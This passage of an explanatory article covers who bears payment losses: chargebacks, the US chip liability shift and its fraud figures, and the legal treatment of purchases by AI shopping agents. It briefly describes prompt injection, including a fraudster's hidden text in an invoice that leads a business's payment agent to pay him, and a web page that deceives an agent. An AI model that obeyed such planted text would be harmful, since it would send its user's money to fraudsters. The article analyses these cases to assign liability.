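2. The issuer looks into the complaint. If it seems justified, the issuer credits the user and sends a chargeback through the card scheme.
3. The acquirer, the shop's bank, takes the €280 back from the shop, usually with a fee.
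4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as proof of delivery or a signed mandate.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the card scheme decides under its own rules.

If the shop has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss, so it has a reason to be careful about which shops it serves. A shop with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its ability to take cards, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

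### The chip liability shift

Until 2015, US issuers generally bore the losses from fraud in shops (U.S. Payments Forum, *EMV Fraud Liability Shift*, 2017). A shop therefore had little reason to buy a chip terminal, because it would pay for the terminal while the issuer got most of the savings. In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that liability for this fraud would change on 1 October 2015. They later gave fuel stations until October 2020.

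| Does the genuine card have a chip? | Can the shop's terminal read chips? | Who bears the loss from a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The shop, through its acquirer |
| No | Yes | The issuer |
| Yes | Yes | The issuer |
| No | No | The issuer |

Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that the share of in-person card payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, though prepaid cards reached only 60%. The timing makes it likely that the liability shift contributed a good deal, but no comparable country kept the old rule as a control.

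The rule also gave issuers less reason to block a copied card quickly, because they could pass on the cost of every counterfeit payment. In 2016, Visa stopped issuers from charging back counterfeit payments under $25 and limited them to ten chargebacks per card, after which the issuer paid, according to The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants*.

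### Did fraud fall?

The answer depends on the source. The central-bank figures below cover only debit cards and measure counterfeit losses in cents per $100 spent in shops.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visa (2019) | Counterfeit losses at shops that had upgraded, September 2015 to March 2019 | Down 87% |
| Visa | The same at all US shops | Down 62% |
| Kansas City Fed | Debit payments over Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents in 2015, 6.6 in 2017, 9.1 in 2021 |
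| Kansas City Fed | Debit payments over networks that traditionally require a PIN | 3.2 cents in 2015, 4.4 in 2017, 1.7 in 2021 |

These results can all be correct. Visa's figures stop in 2019 and include credit cards, and its most impressive figure excludes the shops where counterfeit cards still worked. The central-bank series runs longer and shows that the early gain on the large networks had disappeared by 2021. Hayashi suspects that criminals copied card data onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that terminals would read the magnetic stripe instead.

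The shift moved fraud losses to merchants more reliably than it reduced them. On the large networks, losses from lost and stolen cards nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100, probably because these networks rarely required a PIN. In 2021, merchants on these networks bore 7.9 cents of in-person fraud per $100, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5.

In many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, criminals moved to online fraud, which chips don't prevent. The US evidence for this is weaker. In a companion study, the Kansas City Fed found that online debit fraud on the large networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before the liability shift, but by only about 2 cents from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2017 to 2019. The card networks also denied that chips had caused a jump in online fraud, but the head of a merchants' group said in American Banker's *Common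 knowledge was wrong* that he was unconvinced.

Merchants' total losses grew anyway, because people bought far more online. At the study's rates, merchants on the large networks would have lost about $360 million to online debit fraud in 2011 and $2.4 billion in 2021.

Online payments have their own liability shift, which matters more for agents. US merchants generally bear the losses from online card fraud, but the loss moves to the card issuer if the customer passed a 3D Secure check, for example by entering a one-time code or scanning a fingerprint. An agent shopping while its user is asleep can't supply the fingerprint, so the merchant may lose this protection unless the card networks accept an approval the user gave earlier.

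### Wrongly billed charging sessions

Electric-vehicle charging seems to have no industry-wide equivalent of the chip rule. ISO 15118 defines messages and certificates, and leaves it to contracts to decide who bears losses. The driver disputes a bill with the mobility provider, which has to settle with the charge-point operator under their own agreement. These agreements are mostly private. OCPI, a common billing protocol, lets an operator cancel a mistaken session by sending a credit record, but it doesn't determine who was at fault.

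This may partly explain why so many chargers still lack encryption. In the relay attack demonstrated by Löw and colleagues, a parked car's owner pays for someone else's electricity. A rule like the one for card chips would charge that loss to the operator if its charger didn't support the fix, and to the provider if the car didn't. An operator that spends money on better certificates now mainly protects other companies' customers.

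### Is an agent's purchase "unauthorised"?

In the United States, a purchase by an agent the user appointed will often count as authorised, even if the agent broke its instructions. In the EU, more depends on exactly what the user agreed to.

For US debit cards, Regulation E limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report a problem within two business days and $500 if they take longer, as long as they report it within 60 days of the statement. The bank must prove that a payment was authorised. But the limits don't cover payments made by someone the customer gave the card or login to, even if that person exceeded the customer's permission, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

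Goodwin considers it largely settled that this exception also covers AI agents, but the Consumer Bankers Association calls its application to agents unclear at best. The association's view seems safer, because the rule was written for people, and a user who approves a restricted payment token gives the agent much less access than a card would.

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the cardholder's loss at $50 but excludes purchases by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority". An agent that looks authorised to the shop may meet that test even for a €400 purchase. The customer can still dispute goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed. A company has less protection for its bank transfers. If the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, the company generally has to pay even for an unauthorised transfer.

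Under PSD2, the EU's current payments directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, as the law firm Ashurst notes. The bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, though a payer who was grossly negligent with their login details may have to bear the loss. Consent can cover future payments. If the payer agreed to "at most €300", a €400 payment is arguably unauthorised, but the bank may reply that it never saw the limit.

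| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen agent credential | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| A web page deceived the agent | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, but the user can dispute tickets that never arrive | Depends on what the consent covered |
| The agent misread the user | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, with some room for a dispute | Authorised if within the agreed limits, otherwise open |

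The stolen credential is the easiest case for the user, who never gave the thief any authority. But it can be unfair to the ticket shop, because the issuer refunds the user and charges the payment back to the shop even though the operator let the key leak. The shop would then need a contract with the operator, or a lawsuit, to recover its money. If the thief takes over the agent, it is uncertain whether even the user is protected, because the order comes from software they appointed.

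RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* imagines a tiny British business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster tricks the agent into sending money to his account by hiding text in an invoice. The owner agreed to let the agent pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the payment was authorised. Britain does reimburse victims tricked into authorising a transfer, but the rules describe a fraudster who deceives a consumer, and nobody has settled whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

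The EU's new Payment Services Regulation may help some of these victims. According to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*, banks and other providers without robust fraud prevention will have to cover their customers' losses in full. The user still pays for an agent's mistake if the bank had robust fraud prevention in place.

The hardest case is a misread instruction. The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, and EU shoppers' usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't apply to concert tickets for a fixed date. With a US credit card, the user could claim that they never accepted the tickets. Goodwin expects some customers to make this claim when they simply regret a purchase, with merchants bearing the cost.

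The user's other option is to claim against the agent's operator. Goodwin regards this as the main unresolved question. In his example, an agent books a flight connection that matches every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A court would have to decide whether the user needed to say that the connection should be possible, based on what the user wrote, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Few people will go to court over €280, and many operators' terms rule out class actions.

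### What networks, regulators and courts have said

Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits and keep records. Goodwin points out that following these rules may protect a company from network fines but not from its own customers' claims. American Express went further in April 2026 with purchase protection for registered agents, according to the website State of AI.

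Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. In July 2026, the UK government consulted on whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for agents (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*). In November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA told firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all and what liabilities this could create (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Regulated firms remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from others.

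A New York enforcement attorney took the clearest position, telling a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This was a panellist's view, not a rule (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Chargeflow (2026), which sells chargeback software, found no law in force in the US, EU or UK written for purchases by agents.

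Court decisions offer only analogies. PYMNTS reports that a US court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them wrong information about a discount. Both cases suggest that a company can't easily blame its software, but neither involved an agent spending a customer's money.

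### Liability for whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent. If a precaution costs *B* and prevents *n* losses of size *L*, its net benefit is

n × L − B

Suppose agents place 10,000 ticket orders of €280 each, and 40 are wrong. With invented but plausible figures, the comparison might look like this:

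| Party | Precaution | Cost | Wrong orders prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Check each order again against the user's own words | €2,000 | 25 | €5,000 |
| Merchant | Hold each order and send the customer a summary | €4,000 | 20 | €1,600 |
| Issuer | Ask the customer about unusual payments | €3,000 | 8 | −€760 |
| User | Spend two minutes reviewing each order | €5,000 | 30 | €3,400 |

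Here the operator should pay. But the whole €5,000 is the user's time, valued at €15 an hour. If a review took one minute, the user's net benefit would rise to €5,900, and by the same argument the user should pay. Nobody has good data for these numbers yet, so the argument is more useful for identifying what to measure than for settling who should pay.

The case for making the operator pay is still the strongest when keys are stolen or instructions are misread, because the operator stores the keys and can improve the software for all its customers at once. The main objection is that the operator can't know wishes the user never expressed, and would end up compensating people for choices they merely regret. The claims from one bad software update might also bankrupt a small operator. Card networks could require registered operators to carry insurance, though this would favour large companies.

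A merchant clearly should pay if its own page contained the hidden instruction. It can also state its refund terms where an agent will find them. But it can't know that the user said Saturday unless the order comes with a mandate. Large merchants can shift the risk to operators by contract, but a small ticket shop probably can't.

The issuer can spot a stolen credential because it sees payments at many shops, and it can block the account within seconds. It is unlikely to catch an agent's mistake over a date, because the payment message doesn't show the date. If issuers had to pay for such mistakes, many would refuse payments from agents.

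There is a case for making users bear some of the loss, since they know best what they wanted and they choose the agent's limits. But they can't inspect the software, and making them pay for every mistake would push them back to reviewing each order. A fixed cap on their liability, like the $50 cap for cards, would leave them some reason to be careful without exposing them to the full cost of a €5,000 error.

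The chip rule avoided much of this argument by tying liability to whether the shop had a chip terminal, which was easy to verify. Agent payments could use a similar test. The shop would pay for the Friday tickets if it ignored a signed mandate for Saturday from the operator, and the operator would pay if it supplied no mandate. If the user signed a mandate that the agent had drafted wrongly, the operator should probably pay everything above the user's cap, provided the user's original request was for Saturday.
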